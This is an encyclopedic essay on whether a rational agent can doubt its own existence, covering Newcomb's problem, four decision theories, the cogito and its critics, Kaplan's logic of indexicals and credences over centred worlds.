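# Uncertainty About One's Own Existence in Decision Theory

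## Newcomb's problem and four ways of being unsure that one exists

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each choice will lead to. The uncertainty is normally about the world around the agent, such as whether it will rain or what another player will do. Philosophers and decision theorists have also asked whether a rational agent can be unsure that it exists at all and, if so, whether that doubt should change what it does.

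Some puzzles about prediction raise the question of whether one exists, even though Descartes's cogito ("I think, therefore I am") argues that anyone who asks this question must exist. In these puzzles, somebody predicts a choice before the chooser makes it. A good predictor may need a detailed model of the chooser, and may also act on the prediction in a way that determines what the chooser later sees, or even whether there is a chooser. This makes it less obvious who is doing the reasoning, and where. The standard puzzle of this kind is Newcomb's problem.

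### The problem and its payoffs

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) introduced philosophers to a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and named it after him. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing, and left. The chooser knows all of this.

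| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. To find the expected value of an act, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
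- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On these figures, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff than two-boxing. It stays higher as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the chooser does now will change that. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full. Then one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Because two-boxing pays more in each column of the table, decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing.

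Dominance reasoning can mislead. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, he forgets that studying raises his chance of passing. Newcomb's problem is hard because the choice has no causal influence on what the opaque box contains, as in an ordinary gamble, yet is excellent evidence of it, as in the exam.

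One-boxers argue that they tend to leave rich while two-boxers tend to leave poor. Two-boxers accept this but deny that it settles the question. They reply that a predictor could just as well reward people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and that this wouldn't make alphabetical order a good basis for decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the comparison fails because Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing regardless of how a person arrives at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intermediate position, on which someone who expects to meet the predictor should train herself beforehand to one-box, since the training will make the predictor fill the box, but one-boxing itself remains irrational when the moment comes.

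### Credence and four decision theories

A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has credence 0.5 that it will land heads. *Updating* means replacing one's earlier credences with credences conditional on what one has since observed. Decision theorists mostly agree that an agent should weigh outcomes by probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Four answers are relevant here.

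**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things are. An evidential decision theorist considers how probable each outcome is given each act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains a million dollars, so she one-boxes.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the rule to choose the act expected to cause the best results. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if she *were to* take one box, holding fixed everything her act cannot influence. That includes the contents of the box, so she takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe CDT as the academic standard, although they reject it.

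The two theories also come apart in medical cases. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist in the simple version of the case refrains, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. A causal decision theorist who likes smoking smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. Many people find one-boxing sensible and abstaining silly, and neither theory in its usual form delivers both verdicts. (Defenders of EDT have a reply: a smoker who notices her own craving already has the bad news, and lighting up adds nothing to it.)

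**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the rule to choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if we imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048, we should imagine the other giving that answer too. A functional decision theorist likewise imagines the prediction changing with her choice, so she one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem she smokes, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on any prediction of her choice.

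FDT requires agents to consider what would happen if their decision procedure gave a different output on the same input. A given procedure can have only one output on a given input, so they must imagine something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they count this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

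**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** is the rule of choosing the policy that looks best given one's credences before any observation, where a policy specifies an action for each possible observation. Dai (2009) introduced the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describing it in terms of an AI that can read its own source code. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, divides the procedure into two steps. The chooser first computes the expected value of every possible policy and selects the best one, then looks up the action it prescribes for the observation that arrives. If the prediction tracks the policy, the expected value before any observation is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the updateless chooser one-boxes.

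An updateless chooser still takes into account what it has seen. In Dai's example, someone draws balls from an urn with five red and five white, and an AI has to give the probability that each ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so an agent who updates will answer 4/9 for the next ball. The best policy chosen in advance gives the same answer in that situation. UDT and updating give different advice only when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as it can when there is a predictor. FDT is closely related to UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also compares whole policies.

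### The transparent variant

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, the chooser can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she foresees that the chooser will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. Suppose the chooser looks and both boxes are full.

EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes. The agent can already see the million, so taking one box provides no further evidence that it is there. Two-boxing yields $1,001,000, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

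A functional decision theorist takes one box. She compares what would happen under each possible output of her procedure for the full-box situation. This calculation assumes that she would take both boxes if she found the large one empty, and that the predictor is again right 99% of the time. If her procedure outputs one-boxing, she gets $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000 in the other, for an average of $990,010. If it outputs two-boxing, the predictor usually leaves the large box empty, and the average is $11,000. The updateless chooser makes the same comparison between policies and also one-boxes.

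Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since this guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that most people who choose rationally will end up with only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves commit in advance to taking one box if they knew the problem was coming. An evidential decision theorist would even pay for a blindfold, because she expects that she would take both boxes if she saw that the box was full, and a predictor who knows this will leave it empty.

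Existence starts to matter in the transparent variant. A functional decision theorist reasons that if the procedure outputs two-boxing when both boxes are full, then very probably nobody ever faces two full boxes and carries it out, yet the chooser seems to be carrying it out now.

### Four meanings of "I might not exist"

The words "I might not exist" can express at least four different thoughts, and an argument that disposes of one may leave another untouched.

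Someone who doubts that he exists may mean that there are thoughts but nobody who thinks them. A man with a headache might grant that there is pain and still wonder whether there is any *I* that has it. This is a real but limited doubt about existence, because he is sure that something is going on and unsure only whether it is happening to anyone. It is the doubt that bears most directly on the cogito.

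A chooser in Newcomb's problem may instead think that she exists, but only inside the predictor's simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether the predictor represents the chooser with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. Notes on paper presumably have no point of view, but a sufficiently detailed simulation might have one just like the chooser's own. So a woman looking at the two boxes could give credence 0.5 to being the person in the room and credence 0.5 to being the simulation that the predictor ran yesterday. She is unsure which of two existing things she is, much as a person who wakes up in a hotel may be unsure which city he is in. She does not doubt that she exists, since she exists on either hypothesis.

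In the transparent variant, the "I" might also be a decision procedure that somebody reasons about but nobody runs. Suppose a predictor, without using a simulation, studies a man's character, concludes that he would take both boxes if he saw them full, and leaves the large one empty. The train of thought that begins "I see two full boxes" then never takes place in him or in anything else. The predictor has only inferred how it would end. If a chooser in front of two full boxes wonders whether *his* present thoughts might belong to such a procedure, he is doubting his own existence, because a procedure that nobody runs is not a person. Some writers use the term *l-zombie* (logical zombie) for a mind that could run but never does. It is unclear whether such a mind could doubt anything, so the chooser's doubt may not make sense.

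Finally, "I might not exist" can mean "I might never have existed". A woman whose parents met by chance on a train can think about how their lives would have gone if one of them had missed it. She is considering a world without her, but she is certain that she exists in the actual one. The same thought arises in decision theory when a creator predicts what a possible person would choose before deciding whether to create that person, as in the Prometheus problem.

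So the absence of a thinker and the procedure that nobody runs raise doubts about existence. The simulated chooser is unsure where she is, and the woman with the lucky parents has no doubts.

### Doubting and supposing

Her case depends on distinguishing doubt from supposition, which are easy to confuse in arguments about predictors. A person *doubts* that she exists if she gives some credence to the claim that she does not exist now. She *supposes* that she does not exist when she works out what would be true if she had not existed, and she can do this while her credence in her own existence stays at 1.

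Supposing something one knows to be false is an ordinary part of making a decision. Someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill will consider taking the $1 and see that it would leave her poorer, even if she thinks she is unlikely to take it. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a deterministic agent, which will take exactly one of its options but still has to evaluate the others. Yudkowsky and Soares call the imagined scenarios "hypotheticals" and compare them to notes on scratch paper. An agent builds them from her beliefs, but they are not beliefs.

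A functional decision theorist who sees a full box and imagines it empty is still sure that the box is full. She is working out what would have happened if her procedure had a different output, in which case she would probably have seen an empty box. Her argument for one-boxing, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, requires only this supposition. A chooser who gives real credence to the idea that nobody is running her procedure goes further, and needs a separate reason for doing so.

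The difference also shows up in the mathematics. The probability of a state *S* conditional on a claim *N* is defined as

P(*S* | *N*) = P(*S* and *N*) / P(*N*),

and the definition only works when P(*N*) is above zero. Let *N* be "I do not exist". An agent who is certain that she exists has P(*N*) = 0, so conditional probability gives her no answer to the question of what the world is like without her. EDT runs into the same trouble with any act that the agent is certain she will not perform. "What would have happened if I had never existed?" is a question of another form. It is a subjunctive conditional, like "if I were to take one box, the million would still be there", and it can have a sensible answer even though the speaker is certain that its first half is false. Causal decision theorists, who already rely on conditionals of this sort, can ask it without any doubt about their existence.

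An updateless chooser also considers her own nonexistence, but for a different reason. She uses the credences that were reasonable before she had observed anything, including that she exists. Suppose a woman was born in 1995. In 1990 nobody could be sure that she would be. At the age of thirty she can still calculate with the 1990 probabilities, which might include a 0.3 probability that she will never exist, even though her present credence that she does not exist is zero.

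## The argument that nobody can doubt their own existence

The woman born in 1995 gives zero credence to the claim that she does not exist now. Many philosophers would say she can have no other credence, and their usual reason comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes.

### Descartes's wording and the standard argument

Descartes wanted to find beliefs that were certain, so he set aside every belief he could find any reason to doubt, however far-fetched. He might be dreaming, so he set aside what he seemed to see and hear. A powerful deceiver might be misleading him even about simple arithmetic, so he set that aside too. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he reports noticing that while he was trying to think everything false, he, who was thinking this, had to be something. He concluded "I am thinking, therefore I exist" (*cogito ergo sum* in Latin), and philosophers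 now call the argument the cogito.

The *Meditations* (1641) reaches the same conclusion without using the word "therefore". Descartes has convinced himself that there is no sky, earth, minds or bodies, and asks whether it follows that he does not exist either. He answers that if he convinced himself of something then he existed, and that nobody could deceive him unless he existed. He concludes, in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, that "I am, I exist" is "necessarily true whenever" he asserts it or thinks it.

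The standard version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who doubts that they exist is thinking.
2. Whatever thinks exists.
3. So anyone who doubts that they exist does exist.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Descartes used "thinking" for any conscious state, including sensations and acts of will, so doubting counts as thinking. He could have used "I seem to be walking" in place of "I doubt", but not "I am walking", because he might be dreaming. The thought also has to be in the first person and the present tense. A reader of the *Meditations* cannot have the same certainty that Descartes is thinking, and Descartes cannot prove that he existed last week by remembering a thought he had then, since the memory might be part of a dream. But as Philosophy Now's *Cogito Ergo Sum* points out, someone who only dreamed of going through the cogito would still be right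 that they exist.

Premise 2 has drawn more objections. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka remarked that Hamlet thought many things, and asked whether it follows that Hamlet existed. McGinn, in *Existence and the Cogito*, uses the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is a detective and thinks but does not exist, and suggests that the self might be like him.

The natural reply is that Holmes thinks only in the stories, and in the stories he also exists. A counterexample to premise 2 would have to be something that really thinks but does not really exist, and fiction doesn't supply one. McGinn takes the point further in *Am I Certain That I Exist?*, where he mentions two characters in Jostein Gaarder's novel *Sophie's World* who believe they are real and then discover that someone else is writing them. They could not use the cogito to prove that they are real. But their discovery is also part of Gaarder's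 fiction, so nobody has ever been in their position. A more troublesome assumption in premise 2 is that wherever there is thinking, something does the thinking, which a few philosophers deny.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only that the doubter exists. It does not follow that she cannot doubt her existence or that she ought to be certain of it, since people often doubt things that are true.

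### Why an incorrigible belief may be neither necessary nor certain

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote a book on Descartes, calls a belief *incorrigible* if it must be true whenever anyone holds it. "I exist" is incorrigible, since a person has to exist in order to believe anything. Williams compares "I am thinking" with sentences whose truth depends on how somebody expresses them. "I am writing" is true if a person writes it down and false if she merely says it, while for "I am saying something" it is the other way round. "I am thinking" is true however she expresses it, even if she only thinks it silently. (Some philosophers use "incorrigible" for a belief that its holder is unable to give up, such as a mother's belief that her son is no murderer. A belief of that kind can easily be false.)

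The belief that one exists is incorrigible, meaning that anyone who holds it is right. But it is possible to exist without holding that belief, as a newborn baby presumably does.

Incorrigibility also does not make a belief a necessary truth, meaning one that holds in every possible world (a complete way things could have been). A woman whose parents met by chance on a train would not have existed if one of them had missed it. "I do not exist" is therefore not a contradiction. Williams compares it to a pupil saying "I am absent" at roll-call. The pupil could have been absent, but he could not then have answered.

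Descartes's phrase "necessarily true whenever" makes this easy to miss. Write □ for "necessarily", *T* for "she thinks that she exists" and *E* for "she exists". The argument supports

□(*T* → *E*),

which means that in every possible world where she thinks that she exists, she does. It does not support

*T* → □*E*,

which means that if she thinks she exists, then she could not have failed to exist. Similarly, it is necessary that every bachelor is unmarried, but no bachelor was bound to stay single.

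A belief can be incorrigible without being certain. A schoolgirl might guess, without checking, that 8,191 is a prime number. It is necessarily prime, so nobody can believe this falsely, and her belief meets Williams's definition of incorrigible. But she is only guessing, so it would be foolish of her to claim certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) points out that a belief in any necessary truth cannot be false, even if the believer reached it by guesswork or wishful thinking.

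Billon (2014), in *Why are we certain that we exist?*, gives an example closer to the cogito. When Descartes thinks "Descartes exists", his thinking it guarantees that it is true. But Descartes was doubting everything about his past, including who he was, so he could doubt that anyone called Descartes existed. The same goes for "the inventor of the cogito exists", because for all he knew, somebody long dead had thought of the argument first.

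"I exist" has an advantage over both of these sentences, because it is true for anyone who thinks it, and anyone who understands it can work this out. Billon does not believe that this is enough for certainty. If a person can doubt things that are true, he argues, it is not obvious why she could not doubt something that her own doubting makes true. He closes the gap with an observation that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" could well be true, yet no rational person can believe it. Applied to the thought "I am thinking", the reasoning has four steps:

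1. Suppose that a rational woman believes that she is not thinking, and considers the matter.
2. She cannot rationally hold a belief while denying that she holds it, so she recognises that she has this one.
3. Having a belief is a form of thinking, so she recognises that she is thinking.
4. She now believes both that she is thinking and that she is not, which no rational person does.

Given premise 2, the same steps rule out a rational belief that one does not exist. They also seem to rule out smaller doubts. If a woman gives credence 0.01 to her own nonexistence and notices that she does, she has noticed herself doing something that only an existing person can do. But someone who reasons badly, or who never reflects on her own state of mind, could go on doubting that she exists.

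Billon thinks that even this derivation is incomplete. It explains why nobody can rationally believe that she is not thinking, but it does not explain the stronger claim that it seems impossible even to *conceive* of being wrong about whether one is thinking. For comparison, a man can easily conceive of falsely believing that it is raining, although he cannot rationally believe that he is doing so. Billon traces the certainty to what conscious experience feels like, partly on the evidence of psychiatric patients who doubt that they exist.

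### Hintikka's reading of the cogito as a performance

In a 1962 paper, Hintikka argued that Descartes recognized his own existence by trying and failing to convince himself that he did not exist, rather than by inferring it from a premise. On this reading, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the sentence "I do not exist" is consistent, but nobody can think it and believe it to be true. The word *cogito* refers to this act of thinking rather than to a premise.

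A later essay by Hintikka (1989) compares Descartes to Mark Twain proving to a sceptic that he is alive. Twain could walk up to the sceptic and say "I exist", but he could also say that the rumours of his death are exaggerated, or make any other remark, because speaking at all proves that he is alive.

Williams warns that the word "performance" can mislead. Thinking "I exist" does not create the thinker in the way that saying "I promise" creates a promise. It can at most give the thinker grounds for being certain that he exists. Williams adds that a full statement of those grounds would have to include the thought "I am thinking", the premise Hintikka wanted to do without.

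Mitton (1972), in *Professor Hintikka on Descartes' "Cogito"*, raises a similar objection using tape recordings. A millionaire records his will, beginning with the words "Now that I do not exist". When his heirs play the tape, the sentence seems to be true. Conversely, kidnappers might kill their prisoner and then broadcast a recording of him saying that he is alive and well. One can avoid these cases by stipulating that a person asserts something only at the moment of speaking, since both men existed at that moment. But Mitton thinks that the stipulation shows how the performance works. Someone who hears "I do not exist" over the telephone knows that somebody is asserting something and that whoever asserts something exists. He infers that the speaker exists, and this inference makes the remark self-defeating.

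Mitton then supposes that Descartes is both speaker and listener. If Descartes the listener does not already know that whatever asserts something exists, hearing "I do not exist" will teach him nothing about the speaker. If he does know it, any remark would show him that the speaker exists, and the odd content of "I do not exist" has no special role. Hintikka accepts in a later essay that any remark would do this. That leaves him without an answer to the first half of Mitton's dilemma, since the listener still needs something like premise 2.

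Descartes denied that he was using a syllogism, and wrote that the thinker recognises his existence "by a simple intuition of the mind", but this does not settle the matter in Hintikka's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an argument can contain an inference and still be self-evident. Most philosophers find it self-evident that if *P* is true, and *P* implies *Q*, then *Q* is true. Descartes could have grasped "I think, therefore I am" in the same way, all at once. The performance reading explains well why "I do not exist" is such a peculiar thing to say, but it is hard to see how the performance could make anyone certain of their existence without the inference.

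### Kaplan on truths that hold whenever someone thinks them

"I exist" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but it is not a necessary truth. The philosopher David Kaplan proposed an explanation in his logic of words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when.

In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan discusses the sentence "I am here now". He considers combinations of a world *w*, a person *x*, a place *p* and a time *t*, and calls a combination proper if *x* is at *p* at *t* in *w*. "I am here now" is true at every proper combination, so it seems to be a truth of logic. But if we evaluate "Necessarily, I am here now" by checking the same combinations, it also comes out as a truth of logic. That sentence is plainly false, since Kaplan writes that he would have been working in his garden but for a few accidents.

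Kaplan solves this by separating two functions that the combinations served at once. A *context* fixes what the words refer to, including who "I" is. A *circumstance* is a situation, actual or merely possible, in which we ask whether the resulting claim is true. The encyclopedia entry *Kaplan, David (1933–)* notes that "I exist" behaves like "I am here now". It is true in the circumstance that belongs to its own context, whatever that context is, but not in every circumstance.

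Suppose Anna says "I exist". In this context "I" refers to Anna, so she is claiming that Anna exists. The claim is true in the world where she is speaking, but false in a world where her parents never met. This does not threaten the cogito, because Anna is not in that other world to make the claim. She can truly say "I might never have existed", since that is about other circumstances, but she cannot use "Perhaps I do not exist" to describe any context she could be in. Supposing that one does not exist differs from doubting that one exists in the same way.

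However, Kaplan's logic does not prove premise 2, because Kaplan stipulates that each of his contexts contains a person. The logic shows what follows once somebody is speaking or thinking, so it would not convince anyone who suspected that thoughts can occur without a thinker.

### Credences over centred worlds

The probabilistic version of the argument needs a way to represent a person's uncertainty about who she is, which an ordinary possible world leaves out. The American philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither god knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that we can be uncertain about our own position in the world as well as about what the world is like.

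A *centred world* represents both. It consists of a possible world and a person in it, called the centre (and usually a time). Someone who gives credence to a centred world thinks they may be that person in that world. A centred world is close to what Kaplan calls a proper combination, but used as an object of belief.

Suppose a woman wakes as the only patient in a hospital room, with no memory of who she is. A library card on the bedside table has the name Nora Lind on it. She considers three possibilities. The card may be her own. It may belong to a visitor called Nora Lind who left it behind, in which case the patient is someone else, say Olga. Or it may be a sample that the library printed with an invented name, in which case there is no Nora Lind and the patient is again Olga.

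| World | Person at the centre | Credence | "I exist" | "Nora Lind exists" | "I am Nora Lind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card is the patient's | Nora | 0.6 | true | true | true |
| A visitor left the card behind | Olga | 0.3 | true | true | false |
| The card is a specimen | Olga | 0.1 | true | false | false |

Her credence in a sentence is the sum of her credences in the rows where it is true. Her credence in "I am Nora Lind" is 0.6, in "Nora Lind exists" it is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and in "I exist" it is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.

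The numbers in the credence column make no difference to the last result. Every centred world has a person in it, and the patient's credences over the whole list must add up to 1. In symbols, if P(*w*, *x*) is her credence that she is the person *x* in the world *w*, then

P("I exist") = sum of P(*w*, *x*) over every world *w* and every person *x* in *w* = 1.

The same is not true of names. If the patient is Nora Lind, "I exist" and "Nora Lind exists" are both about her, but she can reasonably be sure of the first and unsure of the second. Descartes could similarly have wondered whether there was any such person as Descartes.

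A world with no people at all has no row in the table, because there is nobody in it for the patient to be. She can still describe such a world and ask how likely it was that things would turn out that way. (Whether she can then treat her own existence as evidence is a separate problem, since learning something that already has credence 1 leaves all other credences as they were.)

The table makes the argument look stronger than it is. "I exist" gets credence 1 because of how Lewis defined a centred world, and somebody who rejected premise 2 would reject that definition too. She might add a fourth row, in which the patient's thoughts occur but belong to no one, and give it a credence of 0.02. "I exist" would be false in that row, so its credence would fall to 0.98. Thorpe (2022) argues in *External world scepticism and self scepticism* that nothing in our experience rules out a possibility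 of this kind. The table shows what follows if every thought has a thinker, but it gives no independent reason to believe that every thought has one.

### Whether a contingent fact can have credence 1

Even if every thought has a thinker, there is an objection to giving "I exist" credence 1. Many people who think about probability accept a rule, often called regularity, that a rational agent gives credence 1 only to truths of logic. Any particular agent's existence is a contingent fact, so the rule seems to forbid treating "I exist" as an axiom.

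The rule has a good motive because updating can never lower a credence of 1. Suppose a man has credence 0.999 that he locked his front door, then sees something 1,000 times more likely if the door is unlocked. His odds fall from 999 to 1 to about even, and his credence falls to about 0.5. If he had started with credence 1, he would have stayed there whatever he saw, even if the door was unlocked, because P(*E*) = 1 implies P(*E* | *D*) = 1 for every observation *D* with a probability above zero.

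It is hard to see how certainty about "I exist" could make an agent ignore evidence against it. Such evidence would have to be something she is more likely to observe if she does not exist than if she does, and if she does not exist she observes nothing.

Stated carefully, the rule may not apply. Its purpose is to stop an agent from dismissing possibilities she cannot rule out. The hospital patient gives some credence to every row of her table, so she has dismissed nothing, and "I exist" still gets credence 1. She breaks the rule only if it is about how things could have gone. Given Kaplan's distinction, that reading seems wrong. A world in which Anna's parents never met is a way things could have gone, but not a situation Anna might now find herself in.

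A better objection is that a person could misunderstand the cogito even if it is a valid argument with true premises. Similarly, 13 is necessarily prime, but someone's method of checking this can fail, since it might overlook a divisor. To follow the cogito, she has to understand what "I", "think" and "exist" mean, and she may read more into each word than she is justified in assuming. For instance, if by "I" she means someone who has existed for years, the fact that some thinking is going on now does not establish that *she* exists.

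Probability theory allows a precise statement of part of this worry. Let *T* be "I am thinking" and *E* be "I exist". Premise 2 gives P(*E* | *T*) = 1. It follows that

P(*E*) ≥ P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) = P(*T*).

If her credence in *T* is 0.99, the cogito guarantees only that her credence in *E* should be at least 0.99. For the cogito to justify a credence of 1, she must already be certain that she is thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty describes the resulting regress: if each certain belief gets its certainty from another, the chain ends only at a belief that has probability 1 in its own right, and it is difficult to explain how any belief could.

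Descartes raises a similar worry in the third Meditation, where he considers whether some God might have given him a nature that goes wrong even about what seems most evident, including his own existence. Nobody can doubt "I exist" directly while attending to it, but a person can doubt it indirectly by doubting her own mind, just as someone who suspects a calculator is defective can doubt even its answer to 2 + 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Descartes as holding that the cogito falls short of perfect knowledge until he has proved that God is no deceiver, although it acknowledges that many scholars read him differently. On another reading, this indirect doubt can arise only when he is no longer thinking the thought clearly.

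Turning this worry into a number raises a difficulty. Suppose a woman has credence 0.999 that she has reasoned correctly and credence 0.9 that she exists if she has not. Her credence that she exists is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.9999. The remaining 0.0001 has to go to the possibility that she has made a mistake *and* does not exist, but only somebody who exists can make a mistake. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, in a passage that Billon quotes, says that being deceived means having false beliefs, and that having beliefs is a kind of thinking. The objector can answer that the woman may have got this reasoning wrong too. That is true, but the objector still has not described a situation in which she is wrong about existing. Only a general distrust of her own reasoning remains, and it applies just as much to "either it is raining or it is not".

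Probability theorists normally handle distrust of one's own reasoning by modeling agents who make no mistakes in logic. These agents give logical truths credence 1, although the theorists know that real people do make such mistakes. If "I exist" gets the same treatment, an ideal agent gives it credence 1, and an ordinary person may admit that she is not an ideal agent. This seems to be the right place to leave the dispute, and it gives each side most of what it wanted.

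The small remainder would seldom matter for a decision anyway. Let ε be a woman's credence that she does not exist, and let V(*a*) be the expected value of an act *a* if she does. If nothing depends on her choice in the case where she does not exist, then that case has some fixed value *k*, and the expected value of each act is

(1 − ε) × V(*a*) + ε × *k*.

The last term is the same for every act, so for any ε below 1, the best act is still the one with the highest V(*a*). Her doubt could change her decision only if something depended on what a nonexistent person would choose. In ordinary life nothing does, but some puzzles about predictors look like possible exceptions.

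Making "I exist" an *axiom* is riskier than giving it credence 1, because people tend to use axioms everywhere, including inside suppositions. Suppose a woman's parents met on a train that her mother caught only because a stranger held the door. The woman wonders what would have happened if the stranger had let the door close. If she uses "I exist" as an axiom inside this supposition, she will conclude that she would have been born regardless and that she owes the stranger nothing. The sentence is true in every context she could be in, but she has applied it to a circumstance where it is false. An updateless chooser who made the same mistake would misjudge any policy that affects whether she comes to exist.

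### What the argument proves

The cogito proves that anyone who doubts their own existence at a given time exists at that time. With Billon's further steps, it also gives a rational person who reflects on her own doubting a reason to drop the doubt entirely. Both results assume that whatever thinks exists and that there is somebody who thinks.

This argument does not help a chooser in Newcomb's problem who suspects that she is the predictor's simulation. If the simulation thinks, it can correctly make the same argument, so she cannot use the conclusion to work out whether she is the simulation or the woman in the room. If the predictor instead works with pencil and paper, and writes "I am thinking, therefore I exist" in her notes on what the chooser would say, the argument does not apply to the notes. A reader of the notes could infer only that the predictor existed when she wrote them.

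## Whether there can be thoughts without a thinker, and people who say they do not exist

Descartes assumed that where there is thinking, somebody is doing it. The eighteenth-century German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought this went beyond the evidence.

### Lichtenberg's objection

Lichtenberg wrote in a notebook that when we look inward, we find only that certain thoughts, perceptions and ideas are there. He added, in the translation given in Merlo's *A defence of Lichtenberg*, "It thinks, we should say, just as we say, it lightnings." Another entry, which Mengaldo (2017) reprints in German, also compares *es denkt* ("it thinks") to *es blitzt* ("it flashes").

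The "it" in "it is raining" does not name anything. On one view, a person who notices a thought can likewise say "there is thinking", but if she says "I am thinking", she adds an owner that she did not notice. "There is thinking" implies that some thinking exists, but not that a thinker does.

One reply, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, is that a thought needs a bearer, much as a dent needs a surface. McGinn, in *The Cogito*, has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it would only prove that *someone* exists when a thought occurs, whereas Descartes concluded that *he* existed. The reply also assumes what Lichtenberg questioned, that a thought needs a bearer rather than simply occurring, like a flash of lightning.

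In 2012 the philosophers Christopher Peacocke and John Campbell debated whether the meanings of the words in "I am thinking" could justify that judgment. Peacocke claimed that for anyone who has the concepts "I" and "thinks", her own conscious thinking is a conclusive reason to judge "I am thinking". Campbell answered that having the concept "I" may already require knowing that one exists, in which case the cogito could not supply that knowledge. O'Brien's *Ambulo Ergo Sum* (2015) defends Descartes against Campbell, arguing that the cogito does not beg the question on one way of understanding conscious thinking.

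Merlo uses two imaginary communities to reject an assumption he finds in both Peacocke and Campbell. The monoselfists believe, as most people do, that each human brain supports one self. The poliselfists believe that each brain supports several, such as a sensing self, a deliberating self and a desiring self, which think jointly, as three judges issue a joint verdict. When a poliselfist notices a conscious thought, she says "We are thinking" rather than "I am thinking", because she believes that no single self produced the thought. Yet she understands the word "I". If she believes that God is a single self, she will report God's statements in the first person as anyone else would.

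If the poliselfist understands both words, understanding them is not enough to justify "I am thinking". One might object that she misunderstands "thinks", since a thought must have exactly one author. Merlo answers that ordinary speech allows for joint thinking. People say that a jury believes the defendant is innocent even if some jurors privately disagree. These everyday cases do not involve *conscious* joint thinking, but some scientists and philosophers take seriously the idea that a large, tightly integrated group could be conscious. Merlo thinks that even if they are wrong, they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if the meaning of "conscious thinking" ruled out group consciousness.

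The poliselfists would weaken the cogito without going as far as Lichtenberg. On their view, a person could conclude from introspection only that "either I exist or we exist", and either way the thought has at least one thinker. Merlo accepts that each of us exists and knows it, but denies that we can know it by introspection and reasoning alone. He sets aside whether experiences *feel* as though they belong to one person.

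### Thorpe's demon

Thorpe supplies one by changing a familiar argument for doubting the external world. In the original argument, a demon destroys everything outside a person's mind, including her body, but keeps her and her thoughts going exactly as before. If it would have rained today, she still seems to hear and smell rain and believes that it is raining. The sceptic reasons that if she knows she has hands, she knows that this has not happened, but she does not know that it has not happened, so she does not know that she has hands.

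Thorpe's demon goes further. It destroys the external world and every self, including its own, after arranging for all thinking to continue as it would have done. The sound of the rain still occurs, and so does the belief that it is raining, but nobody hears the one or holds the other. The argument, which Thorpe states in the first person, runs:

- **S1.** If I know that I exist, then I know that this scenario is false.
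- **S2.** I do not know that this scenario is false.
- **S3.** So I do not know that I exist.

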